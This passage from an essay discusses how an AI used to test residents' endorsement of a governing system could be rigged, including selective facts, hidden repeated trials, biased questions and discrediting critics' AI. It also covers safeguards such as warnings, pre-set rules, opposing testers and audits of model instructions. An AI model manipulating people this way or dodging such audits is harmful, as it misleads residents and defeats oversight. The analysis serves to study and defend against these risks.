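The easiest protection is to warn participants about the AI. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some participants that language models can have motives beyond accuracy and may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning cut the change in opinion by about 48%. Saying which side the model would argue for made no significant difference. But about half the influence remained, and the protection depends on a dishonest tester warning people about its own AI. Labelling a message as AI-written seems to do even less. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, AI-written messages moved support for policies by 9.74 points on average, and the label did not significantly change this.

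The tester can also benefit from suspicion. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that people are harder to persuade when they think a model is partisan. The governing system could tell residents that its critics' AI is biased, and true criticism would then have less effect.

**Setting the test's rules in advance** prevents the tester from choosing the version, the stopping point or what counts as a pass after seeing the answers. The city would publish all of these, along with the questions and the terms of any restored council, before the first interview. It should also require the tester to report every test, as Orchinik and Rand do for their studies of these warnings. Otherwise a tester could run ten and publish one. But a plan can still be biased from the start. For example, a six-month council with no staff is a poor offer even if the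 tester announced it a year ago.

Testers with opposed interests can catch that kind of bias. The system's operators and the campaigners for a council would have to agree on the plan, and each side would write half of the material. The sides must be evenly matched, because one with a stronger AI could overwhelm the other with claims. The city should therefore hold both to the same number of words and the same pace, which was enough to bring the AI level with the debaters. Even then, the two sides might depend on the same supplier, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies could bias such contests by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Both sides may also share an assumption that neither will question, such as that fast repairs matter most. If the system chose its own opponents, residents' trust in the result would fail Williams's principle, because the power under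 test would have produced that trust.

Even if a tester questions both objectors and supporters, the questions may be harder for one side. "Do you rely on figures that the system published?" will catch many supporters and almost no objectors, while "Did your school teach you to value the council?" will do the reverse. To balance the questions, the tester would need to try them on a few people from each side, and the two sides could reasonably disagree about what balance means.

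Outsiders could check a test if the tester published the AI's instructions, the model version and the conversations, with names removed. *A conversational AI toolkit for citizen deliberation in party primary elections* tries to control the risks of bias with explicit constraints in the model's instructions, and auditors could read such instructions and check whether the model followed them. The volume is a problem, since 800 conversations with 37 claims each contain 29,600 claims. Auditors could use another AI to check them, as the 2025 study of 707 issues did for 466,769 claims. That AI's ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. But checking claims one at a time will not reveal what the AI left out. Publication may also frighten residents, because neighbours can often recognise a person from her story even without her name.

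Real trials, such as elected councils in a few districts, don't rely on predictions, including those from simulated people. But whoever controls the budget can still manipulate a trial by underfunding the councils. Preventing this would require an independent court or auditor with the power to make the city fund them properly, and a city that has lost collective control may no longer have one.

### The case for an AI tester

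Defenders of AI testers can reply that human testers are biased too. A human moderator has political opinions, gets tired and likes some participants more than others. Human persuaders also shift opinions, by 8.3 points for the debaters and 6.9 for professional canvassers. Nobody can rerun a weekend of deliberation to measure how much the moderator affected the result.

Auditors can check an AI for a bias they are looking for much more easily than they can check a human tester. They can start a thousand conversations with the same model under the same instructions, swap the words "system" and "council" throughout the material, and see whether the AI becomes less polite or gives fewer facts. They can do this before the AI speaks to any residents, then correct the instructions and check again.

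Repetition helps outsiders only if they, and not just the system's operators, can run the model. An audit also covers only the version that the auditors examined, and the operators may update it the next day. Even with access, repetition can't settle everything. A resident can have a conversation for the first time only once, so auditors must repeat the test on other people.

Using one AI for every group also spreads any bias that the audit misses. Suppose twenty human moderators each shift their groups by 5 points, ten towards the system and ten towards the council. Their errors cancel out across the city. A single AI with a 5-point bias towards the system would shift every group in that direction. A city could reduce this risk by using models from several companies and some human moderators, then comparing their results.

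### Which tests are easiest to rig

The origins test is the easiest to manipulate. The tester can find an embarrassing cause for almost any preference, and the resident, who hears the account in private, usually can't check it. Interviews recorded before the loss would make the test harder to rig, as long as the system doesn't keep the only copy.

Whoever runs the full-information test can manipulate it by choosing which facts to present. Outsiders can check each fact, which they can't do with most accounts of someone's upbringing, but the tester still controls the selection. An AI that supplies a great many facts is also using the most effective method of changing attitudes that researchers have found.

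Deliberation gives the tester more choices than the other two tests, because the tester sets the agenda and picks the participants as well as the facts. It is still somewhat harder to rig when people meet in mixed groups, because an objector can mention the libraries even if the tester left them out of the briefing. That protection disappears if everyone present has adapted in the same way. It also disappears if each resident deliberates alone with an AI, and the test is then at least as easy to manipulate as the full-information test.

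The restored-options test is the hardest to manipulate if the tester actually restores the option. If the tester sets up a council without staff or money, for example, residents can see that it is a sham and complain about it for as long as it sits. If the tester only describes a council and asks who would want it, a few words about its cost can change people's answers, and the test is about as easy to rig as the others.
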